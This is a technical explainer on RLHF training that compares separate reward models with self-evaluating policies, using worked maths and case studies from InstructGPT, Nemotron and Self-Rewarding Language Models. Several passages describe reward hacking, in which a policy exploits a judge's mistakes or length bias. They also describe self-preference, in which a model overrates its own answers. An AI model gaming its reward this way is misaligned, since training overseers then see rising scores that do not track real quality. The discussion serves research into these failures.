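# Separate reward models and self-evaluation in RLHF: costs, data and reliability

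## The three-stage pipeline and what it means for a model to judge itself

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements about which answers are better. It suits tasks where a good answer is hard to define beforehand but fairly easy to recognise. For example, most people can pick the better of two replies to someone who has just lost a job, even though nobody has a formula for a kind and useful reply. OpenAI trained ChatGPT this way. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the ideas behind the method to economics, philosophy and optimal control.

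In standard RLHF, people compare answers, and their comparisons are used to train a second neural network. That network then scores the language model's answers during training, so people don't have to score every one. A rival approach drops the second network and has the language model score its own answers. However, the label "no reward model" covers several methods with little in common, and telling them apart requires some technical background.

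The language model being trained is called the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning. The policy $\pi$ assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to each possible answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. It generates an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of the whole answer is the product of the token probabilities. The *judge* is whatever scores the answer, either a separate network or the policy itself.

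### From example answers to a reward

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It starts from a pretrained model, which has only learned to continue text, and a set of prompts with example answers, often written by people. Training adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to make each example answer more probable, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

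where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. Out comes a model that answers questions in roughly the style of the examples. What it cannot get from them is any sense of degree, since an example shows one acceptable answer and carries no information about how much worse the alternatives are.

The second stage trains a scalar reward model on preference data. Each example contains a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which introduced InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) took an SFT model, removed the final layer that turns its internal state into token probabilities, and trained the result to output a single number, $r(x, y)$, for a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$. The policy's weights do not change at this stage.

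People never supplied a number, though, only choices. The bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 proposal from statistics that assumes each item has a hidden strength and that people's choices reflect those strengths with some noise. In the form Lambert gives for language models, the probability that a person prefers the chosen answer is

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

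A gap of 0 between the two scores means a coin flip. A gap of 1 gives $1/(1 + e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$, so the model predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time. A gap of 3 gives 95%. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice people made:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big).$$

The loss is 0.31 for a gap of 1 in the right direction, 1.31 for a gap of 1 in the wrong direction, and 3.05 for a gap of 3 in the wrong direction, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses.

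This formula depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the loss. A score of 4 therefore means nothing by itself, and a 4 on one prompt isn't necessarily better than a 2 on another. Ouyang and colleagues had to set the zero point themselves, by shifting the scores so that the human-written example answers averaged zero.

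### Reinforcement learning against the score

The third stage takes the SFT model, the reward model and a set of prompts without answers. The policy writes an answer to a prompt (a *rollout*), the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The rollouts are *on-policy*, meaning that the current version of the policy wrote them. The reward model's weights stay fixed throughout. The quantity to maximise is

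$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x, y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the average reward over prompts from the dataset $D$. The second is the KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a frozen copy of the SFT model. For a single answer, the penalty is $\beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. If the reward model scores an answer 2.0, the policy is 20 times as likely as the reference model to write it, and $\beta$ is 0.1, then the logarithm is about 3, the penalty is about 0.3, and the net reward is about 1.7.

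Without that penalty, the policy can drift towards answers unlike anything in the preference data, where the reward model's scores are close to guesswork. Some of those scores will be far too high, and an algorithm that searches for high scores will tend to find them. The result is *reward hacking*, in which the judge's score goes up but the quality it should measure does not. According to Lambert, many training setups now switch the penalty off entirely for verifiable tasks, where a program can check the answer (mathematics with a known result, code with tests).

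The formula defines the goal but not how to reach it. The classic algorithm is PPO (proximal policy optimization), which uses *advantages* instead of raw rewards. If a typical answer to a prompt earns 5, the update should make an answer that earns 4 less likely, even though 4 is positive. To estimate what is typical, PPO trains a second network, the value model, alongside the policy. At every token, the value model predicts how much reward is still to come. The advantage is the reward that actually arrived minus this prediction. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) notes that the value model is typically as large as the policy.

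PPO also limits how far one batch of rollouts can push the policy. Let $\rho$ be the probability of a piece of text under the current policy divided by its probability under the slightly older version that wrote it. PPO maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\big),$$

where $A$ is the advantage and $\varepsilon$ a small number, say 0.2. Take $A = 2$. Once the policy has made the text 1.5 times as likely, the unclipped term is 3.0 and the clipped term $1.2 \times 2 = 2.4$. The minimum is 2.4, and it stays at 2.4 however much further $\rho$ rises, so there is nothing more to gain from this sample. With $A = -2$ and the same ratio the two terms are $-3.0$ and $-2.4$, and the minimum picks the unclipped one. Here the policy has moved the wrong way, and the full push to correct it remains. The reason for clipping, as *Proximal Policy Optimization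 Algorithms* (2017) explains, is that maximising the unclipped term alone leads to excessively large updates.

All this puts four networks in play: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which the company DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath work, gets rid of the value model. The policy writes a group of $G$ rollouts to the same prompt, and the group's own average takes the place of the prediction:

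$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Suppose the judge scores four rollouts 1, 2, 4 and 5. The mean is 3 and the deviations are −2, −1, 1 and 2. Their squares average 2.5, so the standard deviation is 1.58. Dividing each deviation by 1.58 gives advantages of −1.26, −0.63, 0.63 and 1.26. Every token in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage, whereas PPO uses a value model to estimate advantages token by token. The rest of the objective resembles PPO's, with the same clipping and the KL penalty as a separate term.

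The advantages stay the same if a more generous judge scores the same four rollouts 6, 7, 9 and 10, or if it marks out of a hundred and gives 10, 20, 40 and 50. GRPO discards the level and scale of the scores and keeps only how the answers in a group compare with one another. This helps with self-evaluation, because a policy that overrates all of its own answers by the same amount does no harm here, though overrating some more than others is still a problem.

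Dividing by the standard deviation can amplify noise in the judge's scores. Scores of 2.9, 3.0, 3.0 and 3.1 produce advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, so a difference of a tenth of a point, which could easily be noise, produces as strong an update as a real difference in quality. Lambert describes a proposal by Liu and colleagues to drop the division, along with its drawback. On a hard mathematics problem where one rollout in four is correct, the correct one gets an advantage of 1.73 with the division and 0.75 without it, and rare successes on hard problems may be the ones most worth learning from. If the judge gives all four rollouts the same score, every advantage is zero and the group contributes only through the KL term, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes for problems that every rollout solves or none does.

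A team can choose its algorithm and its judge independently. Practitioners usually pair PPO with a learned reward model and GRPO with verifiable tasks, but Wolfe points out in *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* that either algorithm can take its rewards from either source. GRPO drops the value model, and a team can get the resulting savings while keeping a separate reward model.

### Why DPO is not self-evaluation

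Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes both the reward model and the reinforcement learning loop. The trick is algebraic. For any reward $r$, the KL-penalised objective has an exact best solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x, y)}{\beta}\right).$$

In words, take the reference model, multiply each answer's probability by a factor that grows with its reward, and divide by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to 1. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But turn the equation around to express the reward in terms of the policy:

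$$r(x, y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \log Z(x)\big].$$

The troublesome term depends on the prompt and not on the answer. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two answers to the same prompt, so the term cancels. What remains is a loss that contains the policy, the reference model and the preference data. Write $h_\theta$ for the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for an answer and the reference model's:

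$$h_\theta(x, y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h_\theta(x, y_c) - h_\theta(x, y_r)\big]\Big).$$

This is the reward model's loss with $\beta h_\theta$ in place of the score. If $\beta$ is 0.1, and training has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer by 4 and lowered that of the rejected answer by 6, the gap is $0.1 \times 10 = 1$ and the predicted preference is again 73%.

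In *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO, 2023), the policy trains on pairs of answers already labelled to show which is better, and adjusts its probabilities to fit those labels. It does not write or evaluate any answers during training, so the paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", is easy to misread. The pairs may well come from another model, and a model that cannot compare two essays in words could still be trained with DPO. Someone could later score new answers using the ratio of the trained policy's probabilities to the reference model's, which would be a kind of self-evaluation, but plain DPO does not include that step.

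DPO can still be part of a self-evaluation scheme, because the labelled pairs it needs can come from any source. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, the policy evaluates itself by labelling pairs of its own answers, then trains on those pairs with DPO.

The 2023 paper reported that DPO matched or beat PPO-based methods with almost no tuning, but Lambert, reviewing later comparisons, puts DPO and its variants slightly behind. One suspected reason is that the training pairs come from older or different models rather than the current policy. Another is that the loss depends only on the gap between the changes in log-probability of the chosen and rejected answers. If the chosen answer's log-probability falls by 2 and the rejected one's falls by 12, the loss is the same as in the example above, even though the policy has become less likely to write either answer. The lost probability goes to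 answers that are not in the data.

### Judging by prompt

A scalar reward model only outputs a number. An ordinary language model can also judge if its prompt contains the question, one or more answers and some instructions. It writes a verdict, often after some reasoning, and the training code extracts a score from the text. This kind of judge is called a *generative reward model*, or usually "LLM-as-a-judge" when the model is used without further training.

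The simplest version prompts the judge to score one answer at a time, perhaps out of 10 and often against a *rubric*, a written list of criteria. This takes one call per answer, and PPO or GRPO can use the score directly as a reward. But the scores are coarse, and if the judge gives an 8 to all four decent rollouts in a GRPO group, that group provides no training signal. A gap of 1 between a prompted judge's scores also has no fixed meaning, whereas in a reward model trained with Bradley-Terry it corresponds to a 73% chance that the higher-scoring answer is preferred.

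Pairwise comparison is closer to what human labellers do. Lambert reprints the prompt from MT-Bench, an early test of chat models. It presents a user's question and two assistants' answers, lists qualities to consider (including relevance, accuracy and depth), and instructs the judge to give a short explanation and then pick a winner or declare a tie. It also instructs the judge to disregard the order of the answers, their length and the assistants' names, because judges are prone to being swayed by them. Such instructions are a weak remedy, so a common further precaution is to run each comparison in both orders. This requires many comparisons when every rollout in a group needs a reward. Eight rollouts make 28 pairs, or 56 comparisons with both orders.

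Ranking the group avoids most of those calls. *URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) places a question and all of its candidate answers in one prompt and has the model write a list of scores, one per answer. The judge can compare the answers with each other, and one generation scores the whole group. But one garbled list spoils the rewards for every answer, and the prompt grows with each answer added.

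People may disagree with a language model's verdict, however the model is prompted. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) starts from the finding that a language model's preference labels may not match human ones well, which is a reason to train a generative judge instead of relying on a prompt.

### Measuring answers and measuring judges

Papers on self-evaluation often report two benchmarks side by side, and they test different abilities.

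AlpacaEval measures the quality of a model's answers, not its ability to judge answers. The model under test responds to a fixed set of instructions, a judge model compares each response with one from a reference model, and the result is a win rate. No person reads the answers, so the win rate reflects the judge model's preferences and weaknesses, including a known bias toward longer answers. In 2024 Dubois and colleagues published a length-controlled version of the benchmark to correct for this bias. A further problem arises if the policy was trained on a language model's judgments. If the training judge and the AlpacaEval judge both favor confident prose with many headings, for example, the policy's win rate will rise whether or not people would find the answers better.

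RewardBench measures the accuracy of judges. Each item has a prompt, a better answer and a worse one, and the judge gets credit for scoring the better one higher. Random guessing would get about half of the pairs right. Lambert calls it the first benchmark for reward models; before it there was no common way to compare them. RewardBench counts only the order of the two answers, so a judge that separates them by 0.1 gets the same credit as one that separates them by 5, yet the size of the gap affects the update in both PPO and GRPO. The answers also come from a fixed collection. In training, the judge scores several answers by one policy to the same prompt, which are often much alike, and the policy keeps changing in whatever direction earns a higher score. A judge can do well on RewardBench and still be unreliable under those conditions. Because other models wrote the answers in the collection,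 the benchmark also cannot reveal *self-preference*, a judge's tendency to score its own answers higher than their quality warrants.

### Four arrangements

With a model as judge, there are four ways to set up the third stage that matter for this debate.

| Judge | Output | Weights | While the policy trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scalar model | One number | Its own | Usually fixed |
| Separate generative model | A written judgement | Its own | Usually fixed |
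| Frozen copy of the policy | A written judgement | The policy's, from an earlier moment | Fixed until someone swaps in a newer copy |
| Current policy | A written judgement | The policy's, as they are now | Changes with every update |

The separate scalar model is the reward model from the standard pipeline. A separate generative model may be a commercial system that the training code calls over the internet, or a model trained specifically to judge. *Think-J*, by Huang, He and colleagues, for example, trains a language model to reason before it gives a verdict. Using a separate model is not self-evaluation, even when the judge and the policy are language models of the same family and size.

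Using a frozen copy of the policy as the judge is self-evaluation in a limited sense. The copy starts with the policy's knowledge and blind spots, but the two diverge as the policy trains. This category includes methods that work in rounds, where a fixed version of the model writes and judges answers, and training then produces the version that does both in the next round. When the current policy is the judge, the same weights write and score the rollouts, and the judge changes with every policy update.

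The judges in that table differ in three ways: whether they output a number or a written judgement, whether they have their own weights, and whether they change during training. Arguments about self-evaluation routinely rest on comparisons that change two of these at once. Lu and colleagues, for example, compare a policy that scores its own rollouts with a policy that learns from a separately trained generative reward model. Both judges write out their verdicts, but the self-judging policy shares its weights with its judge and keeps updating it, while the separate model stays frozen. The comparison therefore cannot show which of those two differences produced a better result.

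Calling the judge "the current policy" doesn't specify how it learns to judge. Its ability to judge may change merely as a by-product of training it to answer, or it may be trained to judge directly. Lu and colleagues do the latter by mixing human-labelled preference data into the same training run and rewarding the policy for ranking those answers correctly. The policy then grades its own answers, but it still learns to grade from human preferences, much as a separate reward model would.

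## The case for training a separate reward model

A policy can learn to grade answers from the same human preferences that train a separate reward model, so the case for a separate model depends on what separation adds. Supporters can argue that the reward model's standards come from recorded human choices and that updates to the policy do not alter them. Engineers can also test, repair and reuse the reward model on its own, and they can choose its size freely, even making it several times larger than the policy. OpenAI's InstructGPT had all of these properties in 2022, and so do the Nemotron models that the chip company NVIDIA released in 2025 and 2026.

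### InstructGPT: rankings, pairs and a small judge

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to label data and built three sets of training prompts. The SFT set had 12,725 prompts with example answers. The reward model's set had 33,207 prompts, each with several answers that a contractor had ranked. The reinforcement learning set had 31,144 prompts and no human labels. During reinforcement learning, the policy wrote about 256,000 answers, and the reward model scored them all. Without it, training would have had to pause while the contractors graded the answers, about 6,400 each.

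Each contractor ranked between four and nine answers at a time. Ranking $K$ answers produces $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so four answers yield 6 pairs and nine yield 36. Each answer in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs. When the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model trained on the same answer up to eight times in a single pass through the data and overfitted. To fix this, the team processed each ranking in one step and averaged the Bradley-Terry loss over its pairs. The model then scores each answer only once per ranking, and a ranking of nine answers carries no more weight than a ranking of four.

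The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and the reward model predicted the choices of the labellers it had trained on with 72.4% accuracy. To test it on new labellers, the team split the labellers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy fell only to 69.6%, which is close to the rate at which people agreed with each other. However, all five groups came from the same screened pool, so the new labellers were not very different from those the model had trained on.

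InstructGPT used a single reward model with 6 billion parameters to train policies with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, the largest about 29 times the reward model's size. A 175-billion-parameter reward model could fit the preference data better, but it used far more computing power and its training was less stable. Stability was especially important because PPO's value model started as a copy of the reward model. In preliminary experiments, policies trained with the smaller reward model were just as strong. People preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3, the model it started from, 85% of the time.

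### Nemotron: a judge that reasons before it scores

NVIDIA's recent models get much of their reinforcement learning from verifiable tasks, but they still use a separate judge for the rest. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes RLHF as a distinct stage that follows the verifiable ones and improves the general quality of conversation. But the judge has changed a good deal since InstructGPT.

*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) gives the clearest account. The policy is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 3.2 billion of its 31.6 billion parameters for each token. The judge started as Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, an open reasoning model from Alibaba that uses 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters for each token. It reads a conversation and two candidate answers and reasons about their strengths and weaknesses. It then outputs a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 for each answer and a ranking from 1 to 6, where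 1 means the first answer is far better and 6 means the second is.

NVIDIA trained this judge with GRPO, using the reward

$$R = -10\, I_{\text{format}} - |P_1 - G_1| - |P_2 - G_2| - |P_r - G_r|.$$

Here $P_1$, $P_2$ and $P_r$ are the judge's two scores and its ranking, the $G$ terms are the corresponding values in the training data, and $I_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the output breaks the required format and 0 otherwise. If the data has scores of 4 and 2 with a ranking of 2, and the judge outputs 4, 3 and 3, its reward is −2. Every training pair also appears with the answers swapped, so the judge can't increase its reward by consistently favouring the first or second answer.

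Turning these comparisons into rewards for the policy takes a few more steps. The policy writes 16 rollouts to each prompt, and comparing every pair would take 120 calls to the judge. NVIDIA instead arranges the rollouts in a circle and compares each with the next, which takes 16. Each rollout appears in two comparisons, once in first position and once in second, and its base reward is the average of its two helpfulness scores. When the judge gives both answers in a comparison the same score, the ranking $s_r$ breaks the tie:

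$$s_i \leftarrow s_i + (3.5 - s_r), \qquad s_j \leftarrow s_j + (s_r - 3.5).$$

If both answers get a 4 and the ranking is 2 in favour of the first, their scores become 5.5 and 2.5. This adjustment is fairly crude, since the tied pair ends up three points apart, while a pair that the judge scored 4 and 3 stays one point apart.

The policy's outputs then began to grow rapidly, mostly because it wrote more reasoning before its answers. The judge never sees this reasoning. NVIDIA distinguishes the growth from reward hacking and compares it to the way reasoning models think for longer to earn better rewards. But the prompts in this stage are mostly ordinary requests that don't need much thought, and the judge's score did not discourage the unnecessary reasoning.

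So NVIDIA added a length adjustment. For a rollout whose reasoning has length $\ell_i$, it computes

$$w_i = 1 - \frac{\ell_i - \ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\min}},$$

where the minimum and maximum are over the 16 rollouts to that prompt. It subtracts the group's average $w$, multiplies by 0.5 and adds the result to the base reward. With four rollouts whose reasoning runs to 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 5,000 tokens, the adjustments are about +0.22, +0.09, −0.03 and −0.28. The length of the final answer gets the same treatment. The rollout with the shortest reasoning earns a further 0.5 if its base reward is in the top fifth of the group, and so does the one with the shortest answer.

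Verbosity fell by 30% during training without a loss of accuracy. Oddly, the formula always gives the shortest reasoning half a point more than the longest, whether they differ by ten tokens or ten thousand. Even with a separate judge, the engineers evidently still had to write part of the reward by hand.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, used the same kind of trained Qwen3-235B judge for a policy with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. The judge has about eight times as many total parameters as the policy and seven times as many active ones, whereas in InstructGPT the policy was larger than the reward model. They kept NVIDIA's scoring and length adjustment but compared all 120 pairs of rollouts for each prompt to get a cleaner signal. When rollouts are arranged in a circle and each is compared only with its two neighbours, its reward can depend on which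 neighbours it has.

Yang and colleagues report results for one run of this kind on Arena-Hard v2, a benchmark on which a language model grades answers to difficult user requests. After 160 training steps, the policy's score rose from 71.5 to 80.7 on hard prompts and from 40.6 to 71.2 on creative writing. A different method, which trained the policy to match the token probabilities of stronger checkpoints, did as well on creative writing and better on hard prompts in 52 steps. However, one of those checkpoints had itself been through RLHF. None of these runs included a self-judging policy for comparison, so the gains are evidence that a separate judge works, but they don't show that separation is the reason.

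### Training the judge on written critiques

A judge trained only on which answer won can receive full reward even if it chose the right answer for a bad reason. Guessing between two answers succeeds half the time. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, where a judge compared two accounts of the causes of the French Revolution. It picked the right one but called both accurate and praised the winner's structure, while the human labeller had marked the other account down for historical errors.

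AI judges often pick the right answer but give a flawed critique. A team at Alibaba compared judges' critiques with human ones and found that when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the right answer, its critique was flawed 26% of the time. The figure was 34% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a small model built specifically to judge. Mathematics problems showed hardly any such mismatch, because it is hard to reach the correct number by invalid reasoning.

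To fix this, they also reward the judge for its reasons. A wrong verdict earns 0 and a right one earns 1, with a bonus if the critique makes roughly the same main points as one written by a person. Another language model extracts the main points from both critiques and measures the overlap. In a check on a small sample of 49 hand-labelled examples, this method identified sound critiques 86% of the time with GPT-5 mini, compared with 49% when the same model was simply asked whether a critique was correct.

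Human critiques are scarce. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) seems to have been the first open collection of general preference data to include people's written reasons, and most datasets still contain only verdicts. Wang and colleagues therefore trained an additional scalar model on the data with human critiques to predict the critique bonus, then applied it to the data without them.

They then used two 7-billion-parameter judges, one trained with the critique bonus and one without it, to train copies of the same 7-billion-parameter policy for 100 steps, and compared the two policies on Arena-Hard v2. Averaged over four language models acting as graders, the policy trained with the critique-bonus judge won 52.3% of comparisons and lost 39.4%, and the rest were ties. It also wrote shorter answers, so the graders weren't just rewarding length. The margin depended heavily on the grader. It was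 23 points with Gemini 3 Pro but under 6 with both Qwen3-Max-Thinking and Kimi K2.5.

Both judges in this experiment were separate from the policy, so the result bears on what to teach a judge rather than whether to separate it. A self-judging policy could presumably learn from critiques too. The practical advantage of separation here is that the team could rebuild the judge's training around a new kind of human data, then use the judge to train an ordinary policy with an ordinary algorithm.

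### Recorded human choices

The first argument for a separate reward model is that someone can trace its standards back to decisions people made. HelpSteer3, one of the datasets behind the Nemotron judges, records such decisions. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports 40,476 comparisons from more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. Annotators needed a relevant degree for science questions and work experience in software engineering for code. Three to five people judged each pair of responses on a scale from "much better" one way to "much better" the other and gave brief written reasons. They could search the internet but not use a language model.

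The agreement was very high, with a weighted kappa of 0.89 (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), but the team measured it after keeping only the three closest judgements on each pair and discarding pairs where even those were far apart. This filtering produces clean training data but gives the judge little to learn from about questions people disagree on.

Some of the judge's standards come from outside the record, contrary to the argument's assumption. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found systematic differences in values between reward models built on Meta's Llama and those built on Google's Gemma, even after controlling for the source and amount of preference data. Some choices in the record were also not made by humans. The safety examples for the judge in *Nemotron 3 Nano* are synthetic. Language models wrote a safe answer and a harmful or needlessly unhelpful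 one, and a fixed rule labelled the safe, helpful one as better.

Even real human choices reflect the instructions people were given. Ouyang and colleagues told their labellers to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because those mattered more. The reward model had therefore learned to put helpfulness first. They also acknowledge that the method captures the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers.

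This argument is strongest against a policy that grades itself with no human data. It is much weaker against a design like URPO, where the self-judging policy trains on human-labelled preferences during the same run.

### A standard that the policy cannot move

A frozen reward model gives the same answer the same score throughout training, so if the average reward rises, the policy's answers must have changed. When the policy and judge share weights, an update that makes the policy write longer answers might also make the judge score long answers higher. The rise in reward would then look the same as a real improvement in the answers.

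When a judge scores answers by comparing them, freezing the judge does not fully fix the standard, because the opposing answers also change. In the circular scheme, each rollout is compared with the current policy's other rollouts, which improve as the policy does. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) instead compares each rollout with one fixed answer per prompt from another model, Gemma 4 31B-it, so both the judge and the opposing answer stay constant.

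This argument assumes that a standard that was right at the start stays right as the policy's answers change, but a policy trained long enough against a fixed judge can find the judge's mistakes. The Alibaba team saw a related problem with the model that predicted the critique bonus. When they froze it, its accuracy gradually declined as the judge's critiques changed, while a version they kept updating held steady. With a separate reward model, engineers can at least choose when to update it. Ouyang and colleagues point out that a team can collect new comparisons on its latest policy's answers and train a new reward model from them, although most of their own comparisons came from SFT models.

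### Testing and reusing the judge

A separate judge can be tested, modified and released on its own. NVIDIA measured its judge's accuracy on two public benchmarks and a private test set before using it to train the policy, and then published the judge's weights. For Nemotron 3.5, it trained a new variant of an existing judge with a penalty for long reasoning, to reduce the compute needed to run it. Ouyang and colleagues also used their reward model to choose among SFT checkpoints, because they had found that its scores predicted people's preferences better than validation loss did.

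The weak point is the assumption that a judge's test results predict how good a policy it will train. *HelpSteer3-Preference* reports a counterexample in which NVIDIA trained one judge on the English-language portions of the data and another on the multilingual portion, then used each to train the same 70-billion-parameter policy.

| | English judge | Multilingual judge |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's accuracy on RM-Bench | 79.9% | 82.4% |
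| Judge's accuracy on JudgeBench | 73.7% | 69.4% |
| Trained policy's score on Arena Hard (62.4 before training) | 87.0 | 69.8 |

Anyone relying on RM-Bench would have picked the wrong judge by a wide margin. JudgeBench favored the right one, but nobody could have known in advance which benchmark to trust. The English judge was also much more easily swayed by length. It preferred a concise correct answer to a concise incorrect one 84.6% of the time, but only 59.8% of the time when the incorrect answer was wordy. The multilingual judge dropped only from 84.7% to 78.3%. Oddly, the judge with the worse bias trained the better policy. One possible explanation is that the language model grading Arena Hard is also somewhat biased toward longer answers, in which case part of the 17-point gap does not reflect quality.

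*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) similarly found that judges with higher RewardBench scores were generally better but did not necessarily produce better policies. How easily the policy could exploit a particular judge mattered more than the judge's score. Testing judges on their own can therefore rule out bad ones, but to choose between two good ones, a team may have to train a policy with each.

### Choosing the judge's size

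The same work has the most direct evidence on reward model size. It compares reward models from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters, each used to train the same 7-billion-parameter policy. The largest gave the best Arena-Hard results, even after a correction for style. With the 7-billion-parameter judge, the policy raised its reward largely by writing longer answers, while with the 72-billion-parameter judge, answer length stayed much steadier. The larger judge also left the policy about 3% more accurate on a set of competition mathematics problems. A policy that judges itself cannot use a larger judge without becoming larger too.

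That seems to conflict with InstructGPT, where a small judge was good enough. The algorithm probably explains part of the difference. Ouyang and colleagues needed a reward model that could also serve as the starting point for PPO's value model. GRPO has no value model, so one of their reasons for using a small reward model no longer applies. The type of judge may matter too. In the Alibaba team's benchmarks, scalar reward models gained little between 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, while generative ones improved substantially between 7 billion and 32 billion. Different developers trained the scalar models on different data, so the comparison is only suggestive.

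In May 2025, NVIDIA researchers estimated that a judgement from a large generative judge cost over 100 times as much as one from a scalar reward model, and thought this made such judges much less practical for RLHF. By December, however, the company was using one to train Nemotron 3 Nano.

The argument also assumes that a stronger judge is available. NVIDIA could train a 30-billion-parameter policy against a 235-billion-parameter judge because the larger model already existed. A laboratory training its most capable model yet has no larger model to use, and the best judge available may be the policy itself.

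## The case for self-evaluation: a model that labels its own training pairs

Most work on policies that grade themselves builds on *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024). The researchers, at Meta and New York University, had an open 70-billion-parameter model write and score its own answers, then trained it on pairs of its best and worst answers. Its win rate on AlpacaEval doubled, and its agreement with human rankings rose a little. But they didn't compare it with a policy that learned from a separate reward model, and replications on newer models have had mixed results.

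### The argument against a frozen judge

Yuan and colleagues claim that training AI systems that outperform people will take better feedback than people can give. Human judgement may limit a reward model trained on human choices, and a frozen reward model can't improve along with the policy. If the policy is also the judge, one training process might improve both its answers and its judgements. Judging involves following instructions (read this question and answer, apply these criteria, give a score), so a model that gets better at following instructions in general may also become a better judge.

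The complaint that reward models are frozen is about common practice, since a team can always retrain its reward model. The conference version of *Self-Rewarding Language Models* replaces it with a narrower complaint, that reward models need more human preference data to improve further. This is fairer, and it makes the dispute partly about the price of data.

The claim about human limits is harder to assess. People can often recognise a better answer than they could write, so a reward model trained on their choices can already help train a policy to write better than they do. Any limit would be set by human judgement, and the experiment could not show a model exceeding that limit, because Yuan and colleagues measured the judge by its agreement with human rankings. A judge that was better than the people who made the rankings would have scored lower for correctly disagreeing with them.

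### One round of training

A pretrained model is a poor judge, so the method begins with SFT. The team trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 example answers and 1,630 examples of judging, both from Open Assistant, a public collection of human-written conversations. Open Assistant has human rankings of answers but no written judgements to imitate, so the team first trained a model on the example answers alone and had it judge the human-written answers. They kept only the judgements whose scores put the answers in the same order as the human rankings.

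Each round of self-training then has four steps:

1. A language model reads eight example prompts and writes a new one. Filters remove near-duplicates.
2. The policy writes four answers to the new prompt.
3. The same model scores each answer three times out of 5, and the training code averages the scores.
4. The answers with the highest and lowest averages become the chosen and rejected answers in a pair. If they tie, the code discards the prompt. DPO trains the policy on the pairs, and the result is the model for the next round.

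The judging prompt uses an additive five-point rubric. An answer earns one point each for being relevant, covering a substantial part of the question, dealing usefully with the basics, being clear and well organised in the style of an AI assistant, and showing expert knowledge with nothing superfluous. The judge writes a justification of up to 100 words before giving the total.

Suppose the new prompt asks how to get red wine out of a wool rug. The scores below are invented.

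| Answer | Three scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Blot, apply cold water and diluted vinegar, test a hidden patch first | 5, 4, 5 | 4.67 |
| Blot, then use cold water and mild detergent | 4, 4, 5 | 4.33 |
| Call a professional cleaner | 3, 4, 3 | 3.33 |
| Scrub hard with hot water and bleach | 2, 3, 2 | 2.33 |

The vinegar answer becomes the chosen one and the bleach answer the rejected one, and the other two are not used. DPO uses only the order of the two answers, not their scores. If the four averages had been 4.67, 4.33, 4.33 and 4.33, the pair would have counted just as much, even though the best and worst answers would have differed by only one point on one of three judgements. Noise in the judge's scores can easily produce a pair like that.

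Iterative DPO is the general name for repeating DPO on fresh answers. The fresh answers remove one suspected weakness of plain DPO. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, classes iterative DPO as on-policy, although the answers go stale during a round. The judge can be a separate model. The 2023 work that introduced iterative DPO used a fixed external reward model, and *TPMM-DPO* (2026) uses a separate 13-billion-parameter reward model to label the pairs in each of three rounds. In Yuan and colleagues' version, the judge is a frozen copy of the policy that they replace after every round.

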